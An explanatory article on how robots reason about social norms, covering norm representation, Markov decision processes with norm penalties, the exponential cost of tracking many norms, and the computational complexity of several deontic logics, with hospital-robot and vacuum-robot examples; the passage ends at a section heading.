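# How robots can reason about many social norms: the cost of considering all of them, and activating only those the context calls for

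## What does it mean for a robot to follow norms?

Norm-aware planning is the area of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies how robots can carry out tasks while respecting the rules of the people around them. A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that has social or legal backing and applies to an agent under stated conditions. A speed limit is a norm, and so is the custom of keeping quiet in a sickroom. The subject matters more as robots enter hospitals, schools and homes, where people expect them to behave acceptably as well as do their work. Much of the research concerns computing time, which may grow exponentially with the number of norms if a planner considers all of them at once. One remedy is to plan with only the norms that the situation calls for.

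Take an imaginary delivery robot in a hospital. It carries medicines and equipment from the pharmacy to the wards. Its planner distinguishes 1,000 task states, each of which records where the robot is, what it is carrying and who is waiting for it. At each step the robot has 6 possible actions: drive slowly along its route, drive fast, wait, speak, load and hand over. The hospital has given it 20 norms, among them these five:

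- In the ward corridors, do not drive faster than 1 metre per second.
- Do not enter a patient's room while staff are examining or washing the patient.
- In a patient's room, be quiet.
- When delivering medication to a patient's room, announce yourself.
- In a medical emergency, you may drive fast, whatever the corridor speed limit.

The emergency norm is an exception, meaning a norm that cancels or overrides another in particular circumstances. The two norms about noise look incompatible. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose both for a nurse-assistant robot and resolve the clash by describing the situation more precisely. The robot generally stays quiet in a patient's room but speaks up when it has medication to deliver.

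A situation's context is the set of features that determine which norms apply. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) list these as the place, the time, the kind of event, the people present and their roles, and the agent's own role. They count an instruction as a norm only if enough people in a community follow it and also demand it of each other. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a habit because, although many people do it, nobody demands it of anyone else.

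### The parts of a norm

A planner needs its norms in a fixed form. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, write each norm as a list of eight parts. For the hospital's corridor speed limit, the list might look like this:

| Part | Corridor speed limit |
|---|---|
| Modality (obligation, prohibition or permission) | Prohibition |
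| States where the norm applies | All task states in which the robot is in a ward corridor |
| What the norm obliges, prohibits or permits | Moving faster than 1 metre per second |
| Activation condition | The robot enters a ward corridor |
| Deactivation condition | The robot leaves the corridor |
| Sanction | A penalty of 2 points for each step of fast driving |
| Issuing authority | Hospital management |
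| Priority (1 is the highest) | 3 |

An application may not need every part of a norm. The sanction can combine a numerical penalty with a restriction on later actions. A driver who commits a moving violation may pay a fine and lose their licence, which rules out driving next week. Similarly, a hospital could bar a robot from a ward after repeated speeding, and the planner would have to account for a different set of future states as well as a lower score.

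Malle, Bello and Scheutz argue that sanctions are not essential to a norm, because a community might uphold one without ever having had to punish anyone. But in a planner that compares actions by their scores, a norm with a penalty of zero has no effect on behaviour, so an engineer must assign a numerical penalty to rudeness even where no person or institution has ever set one.

### From activation to expiry

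The hospital robot keeps all 20 norms in its knowledge base, and together they form the full norm set. At a given moment, most of them may be irrelevant to what the robot is doing. In norm activation, the robot finds that a norm's conditions hold and takes the norm into account. The norms activated in the current situation form the active set. For example, the speed limit becomes active each time the robot turns into a ward corridor and lapses when it leaves.

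Events can activate norms, just as places can. Ribino and Lodato, at the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, describe a robot on its way to collect a packet from a post office. When it bumps into someone, a norm of apologising becomes active, and the robot adds an apology to its plan. At the post office it sits on a free chair. When an elderly person comes in, a norm of giving up one's seat becomes active, and the robot changes its plan again.

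A robot can comply with an active norm or violate it. Suppose a nurse is washing a patient and the robot's next planned action is to enter the room, which would lead to a state that the privacy norm prohibits. In the scheme of Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, the robot first looks for a possible next state that violates no active norm, such as waiting outside the door. If it finds none, it may be able to curtail the norm (limit its scope), or it may calculate that violating the norm and accepting the sanction is the best remaining option.

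Active norms can also contradict one another. In a norm conflict, the robot cannot obey all the active norms, for example when one obliges it to be in the bathroom and another prohibits it from being there. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues resolve these conflicts by ranking the norms, so that the robot obeys the highest-ranking norm and violates the lower-ranking ones that conflict with it. They concede that fixed priorities are a simplification, since the right order may depend on context and culture. A norm ends permanently when the authority that issued it revokes it or when it becomes obsolete, and it can then be removed from the knowledge base.

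### How a planner weighs a task against a norm

A robot in a hospital corridor cannot be certain how its actions will turn out, because a trolley may block the way or a lift may be slow to come. The usual mathematical model for decisions of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another), rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

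An example with two states shows how this works. In the first, the robot is in the corridor with a delivery. In the second, it has delivered and nothing further happens, so the value of that state is 0. The robot reaches the patient within the next step with probability 0.9 if it drives fast and 0.5 if it drives slowly. If it doesn't reach the patient, it is still in the corridor and has to choose again. A delivery earns 10 points, and the discount factor is 0.9.

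Value iteration is a standard way of finding the best policy. It starts by giving every state the value 0 and then improves the values round by round with the formula

V_new(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V_old(s′)]

Here s is the present state, s′ a possible next state, P the probability of reaching s′, R the reward for the move and γ the discount factor. The sum runs over all possible next states. In the first round, driving fast scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and driving slowly scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the corridor state gets the value 9. In the second round, the scores also include what the robot can still earn if it fails to arrive. Driving fast now scores 9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 9 = 9.81, and driving slowly scores 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 9.05. The rounds continue until the values hardly change.

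The speed limit enters this calculation through the reward. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues add the penalty, a negative number, to the reward that the task gives. With a sanction of 2 points for each step of fast driving, the scores come out differently:

| Round | Fast, no speed limit | Slow, no speed limit | Fast, with sanction | Slow, with sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
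| 2 | 9.81 | 9.05 | 7.63 | 8.15 |
| 3 | 9.88 | 9.41 | 7.73 | 8.67 |
| Final | 9.89 | 9.45 | 7.82 | 9.09 |

The norm changes the best policy from driving fast to driving slowly, although this change appears only from the second round of the calculation on, when it accounts for more than one step ahead. In an emergency, the exception removes the penalty, so the robot should drive fast again. The policy can switch only if the model records whether there is an emergency, and such additions make models with many norms large.

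In this example, any penalty below about 0.73 points would leave fast driving as the better choice, and the robot would break the speed limit on every trip. Krishnamoorthy (2019) accepts this consequence in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*. He treats norms as soft constraints, which an agent can violate if it accepts a penalty, and considers agents that reason about whether to comply more realistic over long periods than agents with hard-wired norms. The argument is persuasive for emergencies, where strictly obeying the speed limit could lead to a death. It is less convincing for patient privacy, because the protection would depend on someone having set a high enough penalty.

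Malle, Rosen and colleagues doubt that task rewards and norm penalties belong on the same reward scale. They point out that saved time or energy is easy to measure, while the value of politeness is often symbolic and may change with the situation. They suggest treating efficiency as a norm too. Each norm would have a force between −1, for the strongest prohibition, and +1, for the strongest prescription, and "be efficient" might count as a mild prescription of 0.3. Community members would then teach the robot how to balance speed against courtesy. The robot would be penalized for violating norms but not rewarded for complying with them, since it would otherwise collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it happens not to be breaking.

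### Polynomial and exponential growth

For the full delivery task without norms, one round of value iteration adds up to 6 million terms (1,000 states × 6 actions × up to 1,000 next states), which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. If the hospital doubled the number of task states to 2,000, the maximum would quadruple to 24 million. This growth is polynomial, meaning that the work increases as a fixed power of the problem's size.

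In exponential growth, every additional item multiplies the work by a fixed factor. The table compares the square of a number n with 2 to the power of n, and gives the time that a computer doing a million steps per second would need for the latter:

| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | A thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 400 | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | 1,600 | About 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
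| 60 | 3,600 | About 1.2 quintillion | 36,500 years |

In the exponential column, a computer a thousand times as fast handles only about ten more items in the same time. Computer scientists therefore call a problem tractable if they can solve it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size. The label is only a rough guide to speed, since at n = 20 the polynomial n¹⁰ is about ten million times as large as 2ⁿ. As n increases, though, the exponential eventually overtakes any polynomial.

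### Many norms over many years

Twenty norms is a small number compared with real rule books. *The Highway Code*, the official rules of the road for England, Scotland and Wales, has rules numbered up to 307, plus H1 to H3 in its introduction. The number of norms is higher still, since rule 288 on road works alone contains ten separate instructions. Some rules are legal requirements, marked "MUST" or "MUST NOT", and breaking them can bring a fine, penalty points, disqualification or prison. The rest are advisory, although a court may use a failure to follow them as evidence of liability. A robot car would need to represent both kinds of rule, which carry very different sanctions.

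Everyday social norms are harder to count. The largest figure here comes from *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 155,423 norms covering 70,215 situations, gathered from paid annotators in the United States. Each entry pairs a behaviour with a situation and labels it expected, okay or unexpected. In a hospital, for example, a young child may dance in the waiting room, but people would not expect an adult visiting a dying relative to dance. The total calls for some caution because many entries are variants of one another, and when other people checked a sample, they judged only around half of the entries correct in every respect, by majority vote. The collection is still good evidence that small changes of person or place can reverse a norm, and therefore that a short list of general rules will not cover daily life.

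A robot built for long-term autonomy, meaning months or years of work, meets more of this variety than one built for a single demonstration. The hospital opens a new wing with its own rules. Visitors, trainees and agency nurses come and go. The robot starts to deliver meals and has to follow norms about food allergies as well as medication. The number of contexts also grows. Malle, Rosen and colleagues would begin with a dozen or so broad ones, such as hallway, break room and patient room, and then split the patient room according to whether the patient is alone, with a doctor or with a visitor.

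Norms also change. The Highway Code's list of *Updates* shows that the amendments of 29 January 2022 added the three H rules and revised or renumbered nearly fifty others. In September 2023 the Code added a new national speed limit for built-up areas in Wales, 20 miles per hour instead of 30. A car with the old limit in its knowledge base would have kept planning by a rule that no longer applied.

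People manage all this without reviewing everything they know about proper behaviour before each step. The hospital robot, alone in a lift with a box of bandages, seems not to need norms about announcing medication or patient privacy. But the lift doors will open onto a ward, and a plan made in the lift may depend on the norms that apply there. If a single MDP guides the robot, Krishnamoorthy writes, "every norm must be considered at every step". Does the robot have to consider all of its norms each time it acts?

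## Why does planning with every norm become unaffordable?

The hospital robot can easily check all 20 of its norms at every step. Deciding which norms to give up when active ones conflict is harder, and planning ahead while tracking the robot's status under each norm at every future step is harder still. "Considering every norm" can mean any of these three tasks, and the computation they require grows at very different rates.

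### Checking norms and choosing between them

Checking which norms apply takes little computation. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues assume that the robot has direct access to the features of its situation, so testing whether a norm's activation condition holds takes a fixed amount of time, and 1,000 norms need 1,000 tests. Some norms, such as "do not interrupt anyone who is speaking", have to be tested for each person present. Twenty such norms on a ward with 30 people would need 600 tests, which is still trivial for a computer. Working out from a camera image whether a nurse is washing a patient takes much longer than looking up a stored value, but even then the work grows only in proportion to the number of norms.

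Conflicts between norms are harder to deal with. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, a single pair of incompatible obligations implies that everything is obligatory. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) avoids this by having the agent look for a set of norms that it can obey together. Each norm has a weight that reflects its importance, and among norms of equal rank the agent keeps the compatible set with the greatest total weight.

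Suppose the hospital robot is in a patient's room, where being quiet has a weight of 5. It also has medication to announce and a nurse's question to answer aloud, each with a weight of 3. If the robot follows only the heaviest norm, it stays quiet and breaks two norms with a total weight of 6, whereas speaking would break only the quiet norm, with a weight of 5. To be sure of finding the best choice, the robot may have to compare every combination of norms to keep and drop. Three norms give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and 20 norms give 2²⁰, or just over a million.

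A strict ranking, like the one Krishnamoorthy and colleagues use, avoids this search. The robot goes down the list once and keeps each norm that is compatible with those it has already kept. A ranking ignores totals, though, so in the example the robot would stay silent and neglect both of its other duties. With weights, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. But the search only has to cover norms that are active and in conflict at that moment, and for three such norms, eight comparisons are enough.

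### How norm statuses multiply the states

Planning ahead takes more computation because the robot has to prepare for situations it may never meet. Assume for now that the robot must track all 20 norms, and that each norm has a status with two values, such as "duty outstanding" and "duty done". Each state of the planning model then consists of a task state and 20 statuses. The first norm doubles the number of states, because each task state can occur with either value of the norm's status. Each additional norm doubles the number again, so n norms turn 1,000 task states into 1,000 × 2ⁿ states. An MDP that includes the full norm set is called a full normative MDP.

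The actions can multiply in the same way. If the robot can choose at each step whether to keep or suspend each norm, driving slowly while keeping every norm is a different action from driving slowly while suspending the privacy norm. With n norms, each of the 6 original actions then has 2ⁿ versions.

| Norms tracked | States | Actions in each state, with a keep-or-suspend choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6 |
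| 1 | 2,000 | 12 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 192 |
| 10 | About 1 million | 6,144 |
| 20 | About 1.05 billion | About 6.3 million |
| 30 | About 1.07 trillion | About 6.4 billion |

Planning with value iteration takes many rounds. Suppose one round for the delivery task takes a hundredth of a second without norms. With 20 norm statuses, there are about a million times as many states, and a round takes nearly 3 hours. If the robot can also keep or suspend each norm, a round takes about a million times longer still, or about 350 years.

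Memory is also a problem. Storing one 8-byte value for each of 1.05 billion states takes about 8.4 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Ten more norms raise this to 8.6 terabytes. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues used a much larger machine and still could not compute their full normative MDP for more than 20 norms.

These figures are upper bounds for statuses with two values, and the robot may be able to reach far fewer combinations. If at most two of the 20 duties can be outstanding at once, there are only 211 possible combinations (1 with none, 20 with one and 190 with two). That makes at most 211,000 states instead of 1.05 billion. Norms that always start and end together also add no more combinations than a single norm would. A program that builds its model from the starting state, adding only states that some action can lead to, would never create the impossible ones.

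On the other hand, two values may be too few. If the robot has to return a borrowed pump within 10 minutes, it needs to know how much time is left. If it counts in whole minutes, this status has 12 values: no pump borrowed, each number of minutes left from 10 down to 1, and overdue. Two such deadlines multiply the number of states by up to 144.

### Which norms need a memory?

Many norms add no states. An MDP assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The corridor speed limit fits this assumption. Each task state already includes the robot's location, so the planner only has to penalize fast driving in the corridor states. The model still has 1,000 states and 6 actions.

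If all 20 norms were of this kind, a program could go through the 6 million possible moves once and add at most 20 penalties to each. That makes at most 120 million additions, and doubling the number of norms would double that. After these additions, planning would take as long as it did without norms.

The norm about announcing medication is different because the planner can't tell from the task state whether to apply the penalty. When the robot is in a patient's room with the patient's tablets, its location, its load and the person waiting for it are the same whether or not it has made the announcement, but handing over the tablets breaks the norm only if it hasn't. The planner therefore needs an extra feature that records whether the robot has made the announcement. In the worst case, this doubles the number of states. But the feature only matters when the robot is in a patient's room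 with medication. If that is true of 100 of the 1,000 task states, the total rises only to 1,100.

The robot also needs memory to track promises and deadlines, for the same reason. If a nurse asks it to stay out of room 12 until the doctor has visited, whether the prohibition still applies depends on a visit that may have happened an hour ago without changing the task state.

The emergency exception depends on whether there is currently an emergency, which the delivery robot's task states do not include. Adding this feature doubles the model to 2,000 states, but any number of emergency norms can then use it without making the model larger. The size of the model therefore depends on how many separate facts the norms refer to, which may be far fewer than the number of norms.

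A sanction can also require a memory even when the norm does not. A fixed penalty for speeding requires no memory. But if the hospital bars the robot from a ward after its third speeding offence, the planner has to track whether the robot has committed zero, one or two offences, or is already barred. That one speed limit then multiplies the number of states by up to four.

### A vacuum robot with four norms

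Kasenberg and Scheutz, at Tufts University, designed a planner that can handle norms that depend on earlier events and conflicts between norms. They write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic: "at the next step", "at some future step", "at all future steps" and "until". The norm about announcing medication could be written as "do not hand over until you have announced yourself".

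A program then converts each formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states of its own that moves between them as events occur. For a single delivery, the automaton for the announcement norm could have three states. It starts in "waiting" and moves to "satisfied" if the robot announces itself, or to "failed" if the robot hands over the tablets first. Norms such as "always keep the rooms clean" have no end date, so the automata must handle endless sequences of events. Whether a sequence satisfies a norm depends on which of the automaton's states recur forever and which eventually stop occurring.

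The planner next combines the automata with the robot's MDP in a product MDP. A product state consists of a task state s and one automaton state for each norm. With a single norm in automaton state q, the transition probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ when the robot reaches s′, and 0 otherwise.

The automaton only keeps a record and adds no uncertainty of its own. With n norms, the number of product states is the number of task states multiplied by the sizes of all n automata. If each of the hospital's 20 norms had a three-state automaton, the product would have at most 1,000 × 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 trillion.

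A planner could look for the policy that is most likely to satisfy every formula. When norms conflict, however, this probability may be zero for every policy, and the planner cannot tell a good policy from a terrible one. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend any norm for a step at a time. While a norm is suspended, its automaton stays where it is and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The total violation cost is

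Σ γᵗ × (the weights of all norms suspended at step t)

summed over all future steps, where γ is the discount factor. The planner looks for groups of states in which the robot can remain for ever while meeting the requirements of the automata, and uses value iteration to find the cheapest way of reaching such a group and staying there. It does this once, before the robot starts to move. As events unfold, the robot reconsiders which norms it should count as having suspended in the past and picks the interpretation with the lowest total cost.

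They tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner in a home with two rooms. A person moves between the rooms with a probability of 0.125 at each step and, in the first three scenarios, makes a new mess with a probability of 0.2. The robot has a limited battery, and some kinds of mess can damage it. The discount factor is 0.99. There are four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
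| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot fully obey because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It cleans for as long as it can, then suspends the norm while it recharges. If it never recharged, it would soon have to suspend the norm permanently.

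The second scenario adds the norm against damage and a puddle that would harm the robot but evaporates in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for vacuuming up the water, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes there and cleans it up.

In the third scenario there is broken glass on the floor, which would damage the robot and injure the person. The robot now also has the norm against injury. Leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, because the person may walk in. Vacuuming it up carries a penalty of 200, so the robot does that and accepts the damage.

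The fourth scenario includes all four norms and lets the robot warn the person, who may be on the phone. The warning takes one step and has a 0.8 probability of interrupting a call. The robot would then leave the glass and suspend the cleaning norm permanently. The expected cost is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 for the interruption plus 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) for the permanently dirty floor, or 103.96. This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass.

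These choices are sensible given the weights, but the last one also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for a permanently dirty floor would be 200 rather than 100. The total penalty for the warning would then be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less than present ones. For a robot that works for years, the discount factor could matter as much as the weights.

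They also acknowledge that the time and memory their method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, and they expect it to become intractable even for moderately sized sets. They attribute much of this to the product MDP, in which both the states and the actions multiply. With four norms, each ordinary action has 16 versions. As a remedy, they suggest using heuristics to identify which norms are likely to be relevant.

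The paper's own example may not need so much computation, though. Three of the four norms have the form "always keep this true", and the robot can tell from the current state whether a room is dirty or someone has been hurt. The total penalty for such a norm is lowest when the robot suspends it in exactly the steps where it is broken. Adding a penalty equal to the norm's weight in each of those steps would give the same total without an automaton or a keep-or-suspend choice. The product MDP is worth the computation for norms about promises, deadlines and the order of events, but building one for every norm in the knowledge base is wasteful.

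### Does a normative MDP put norms into its states?

Moser Silva Fagundes and others developed another well-known model, the normative Markov decision process, for agents that have to decide whether to obey a rule. *Representing and Evaluating Electronic Contracts with Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2012) applies it to a simulated market for aircraft engine parts. A manufacturer considering contracts with airlines and suppliers needs to estimate how profitable the contracts would be and how likely the manufacturer is to break their terms.

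In their 2012 summary of this model, Fagundes and his co-authors extend the MDP with a set of norms as an additional component. A norm picks out states that the agent must be in or must avoid, and a sanction consists of a penalty and a forced move to another state. *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) likewise describes norms as penalties attached to states and as conditions on which states the agent can enter. These descriptions do not support the account by Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, who write that the model includes the full set of norms in the state space, which leads to a combinatorial explosion. If it did, planning with it would require as much computation as the billion-state version of the hospital model.

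*Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) likewise treats states and norms as separate parts of a normative MDP. Its formal definition has six parts: states of the world, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, norms, and the probability that someone detects each violation. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells, one of which is a no-parking zone. The norm changes the agent's expected reward for stopping in that cell but doesn't change the size of the grid.

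*Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, by Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, describes each state of a traffic simulation by features such as the agent's lane and direction of travel. In each of the eight lanes, a norm obliges agents to travel in a given direction. A program can find violations of a norm by listing the states in which an agent is in that lane but facing the wrong way. If the authorities detect a violation, they penalise the agent and turn it round. The lane and direction already contain all the necessary information here, so the program doesn't need to track a separate two-valued status for each of the eight norms, which would multiply the number of states by up to 256.

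The expected penalty is smaller when a violation may go undetected. In the corridor example, the hospital robot stopped speeding only if the expected penalty for each step of fast driving was more than about 0.73 points. If the hospital imposes a 2-point sanction on 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.6 points, so a self-interested robot would go back to driving fast. The chance of detection therefore affects the robot's behaviour, but it adds no states as long as the sanction is only a number.

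Forced moves and lasting restrictions are more complicated, because the robot's later options depend on whether it has been caught. An earlier model, from Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski's *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, handles this by creating one copy of the agent's MDP for each norm the agent considers violating. In the copy, the agent faces the consequences of having been caught, such as being unable to take certain actions. An agent that violates the norm moves into the copy with a probability equal to the chance of detection, and otherwise continues in the original MDP.

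For the hospital robot, the original and 20 copies would make 21,000 states, because each copy adds to the total instead of multiplying it. But a robot caught breaking two norms might face two restrictions at once, and one copy per norm cannot represent that combination. Adding a copy for every possible combination of sanctions would bring the total back to 1.05 billion.

In the same model, norms that the agent has decided to obey make planning easier, because the planner deletes prohibited actions and, where an action is obligatory, deletes all the others. If 400 of the hospital robot's task states are in ward corridors, a strict ban on speeding there removes 400 of the 6,000 combinations of state and action the planner would otherwise evaluate.

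The normative MDP puts norms into its rewards and transitions, so it needs more states only if the norms or sanctions refer to something that the task model leaves out. In the more demanding case that Krishnamoorthy and colleagues test, each norm has its own state and action variables, and a model that includes all of them at once grows exponentially.

The hospital robot's planning time depends heavily on which kinds of norms it has. Suppose that 14 of its 20 norms can be judged from the task state and the other 6 each need a two-valued memory. The model then has at most 64,000 states, and a round of value iteration takes about two-thirds of a second. The robot can easily plan at that speed, but each additional promise or standing instruction it has to remember separately can double the time.

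## Is all reasoning about norms this hard?

Planning is only one task that requires reasoning about norms. When a patient asks the hospital robot to open the curtains, it has to work out whether it has a duty to do so now. Before the robot starts work, an engineer may want to know whether its delivery routine can ever break a rule. Some of these questions take a single pass through the norms, while others can take even more computation than solving the full normative MDP. The amount depends on the exact question and on how much the norm language can express.

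### Complexity classes

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the time or memory they require in the worst case:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, although finding that proof may take much longer. "Is there a delivery route that breaks no rule?" is an example, because the route itself is the proof.
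- coNP contains the problems with a quick check for "no". A single route that breaks a rule proves that not all routes comply.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- Doubly exponential time covers problems that may take around 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps. That is 4.3 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6.

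A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

### A rule about curtains

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) studies a format for norms that lawyers, ethicists and care experts can write in ordinary language. These norms are called SLEEC rules, after the initials in the title. In one example, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when a user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

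To translate the rule into logic, an engineer first gives each fact and duty a letter. The facts, which the robot can sense, are a (the user asks), d (the user is dressed) and h (the user is highly distressed). The duties are o (open the curtains), n (do not open them) and s (say why).

Troquard and colleagues translate "X unless Y" as "if not Y, then X". They don't add "if Y, then not X", because a sentence like "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open what happens if she is in Rome, where she might join remotely. When a norm continues with "in which case Z", they add "if Y, then Z".

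The second "unless" in the curtain rule modifies the first exception, so the engineer applies the same translation again inside it. The result is three simple conditionals:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a ∧ d → o | Asked, and the user is dressed: open the curtains |
| a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s | Asked, and the user is undressed but not highly distressed: leave them closed and say why |
| a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o | Asked, and the user is undressed and highly distressed: open the curtains |

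Each line repeats the conditions of the lines before it, so the translation can be longer than the original, but its length grows at most with the square of the rule's length. The curtain rule has 8 conditions after translation, and a rule with ten "unless" clauses would have 76.

If the robot knows the values of a, d and h, it can work out its duties directly, and 1,000 rules of this kind take about 1,000 such checks. But Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, even if every condition and duty is a single letter or its negation. The difficulty arises when the robot doesn't know some of the facts, or when the conclusions of some rules serve as conditions in others. A duty then follows only if it holds in every combination of values that the rules allow, and thirty unknown facts have about a billion combinations.

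The problem is in P if all conditions are negated letters and all duties are plain ones. Troquard and colleagues call such restrictions drastic, and the curtain rule as written does not meet them. It does if its double duty is split in two and the letters are renamed so that one stands for "the user has not asked" and another for "the user is not highly distressed", because all three conditions then become negations. This renaming fails if another rule applies only when the user is dressed, since that rule needs the letter d without a negation.

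Troquard and colleagues also ran the rule in Prolog and in answer set programming, two kinds of logic programming. Their programs treat any fact missing from the database as false, so there are no unknowns to search through. A robot that cannot tell whether a patient is dressed will treat her as undressed and keep the curtains closed, which is a sensible default. But if it fails to notice that a patient is distressed, it will treat her as calm. The programs gave the right duties in these small examples. The paper reports no running times, so it doesn't show how well the approach works with hundreds of rules.

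### Exceptions in linear time

Defeasible logic is designed for rules that hold by default but can give way to contrary evidence. A priority settles which of two conflicting rules wins. A defeater is a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot support one. Four of the hospital robot's norms fit this format well:

- In a ward corridor, drive slowly.
- In an emergency, the duty to drive slowly may not hold (a defeater).
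- In a patient's room, be quiet.
- When delivering medication to a patient's room, speak (with priority over the norm about quiet).

In an emergency, the defeater removes the duty to drive slowly without creating a duty to drive fast, as a permission should. If the last norm had no priority, the robot could not conclude whether to speak, because opposing rules of equal priority block each other.

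Maher proves in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that a computer can find all the conclusions of such rules in linear time, so twice as many rules of the same length take twice as long. This holds for the propositional form of the logic, in which rules refer to specific facts and contain no variables. The program first rewrites priorities and defeaters as ordinary rules. It then repeatedly deletes conditions it has established and rules that can no longer apply, collecting conclusions as it goes. It never has to compare combinations of norms.

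Default logic, another way of handling exceptions, does require such comparisons. When two default rules conflict, a reasoner may apply either one, which can lead to several sets of conclusions. A cautious reasoner accepts only the conclusions found in every set. Maher notes that deciding whether a conclusion is in every set is coNP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in coNP), even for very simple rules.

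Defeasible logic is fast, but its priorities, like a strict ranking, ignore the total weight of the duties on each side. Reasoning can also take much longer when rules contain variables. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) proves that a related logic takes linear time for propositional rules but exponential time for arbitrary ones. On a ward with 30 people, a norm about any one person stands for 30 propositional rules, a norm about any two people for up to 900, and a norm about any three for up to 27,000. The exponent is the number of people mentioned in a single norm. Most everyday norms mention only one or two, so a long list of them need not be a problem.

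### Conflicts and permissions

Input/output logic uses a set of norms to derive obligations from facts. Each norm is a pair (a, x), meaning "given a, x is obligatory", where a and x can be any formulas of ordinary propositional logic. The four basic versions differ in whether they allow reasoning by cases and whether obligations can be reused as inputs.

Sun and Robaldo, in *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic*, proved that deciding whether an obligation follows is coNP-complete in three of these versions, but left the exact complexity class of the fourth open. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023), in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, later proved that the problem is coNP-complete in all four.

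Sun and Robaldo's proof that the problem is this hard uses an empty set of norms. The only outputs are then logical truths, and recognising a logical truth is already coNP-complete. The result therefore shows that arbitrary formulas are hard to reason about, but gives no reason to think that each additional norm doubles the work.

Conflicts make the problem harder. Suppose a dinner has three norms: if Alice comes, Bob must be invited; if Bob is invited, Carol must be too; and if Carol is invited, Alice must not be. If Alice is coming, the three norms cannot all hold, but any two can. Sun and Robaldo describe two ways to proceed. A credulous reasoner accepts any obligation that follows from at least one of the largest compatible sets of norms, so it must invite both Bob and Carol. A sceptical reasoner accepts only obligations that follow from all of these sets, so it does not have to invite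 either of them.

Both kinds of reasoning are complete for classes at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. At this level, even checking a proposed proof can require solving an NP-complete problem. The search over sets of norms resembles the search for the best group of weighted norms in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, except that each compatibility check can also be hard.

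Questions about permission also differ in difficulty. In three of the four versions, deciding whether an action is permissible because no norm forbids it is NP-complete. An action is permitted in a stronger sense if prohibiting it would contradict the norms already in force. For example, if everyone over 18 may vote, a ban on voting by people with salaries would contradict that norm for anyone over 18 who has a salary. Finding such contradictions is again at the second level, because the reasoner has to search for a situation in which they occur.

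Standard deontic logic can be even harder. It is a modal logic, so it can place one obligation inside another ("it ought to be that staff ought to report errors"). Sun and Robaldo compare input/output logic with modal logic, which is PSPACE-complete, and conclude that the complexity of their own systems is "not astonishingly high".

### One delivery round or every possible round

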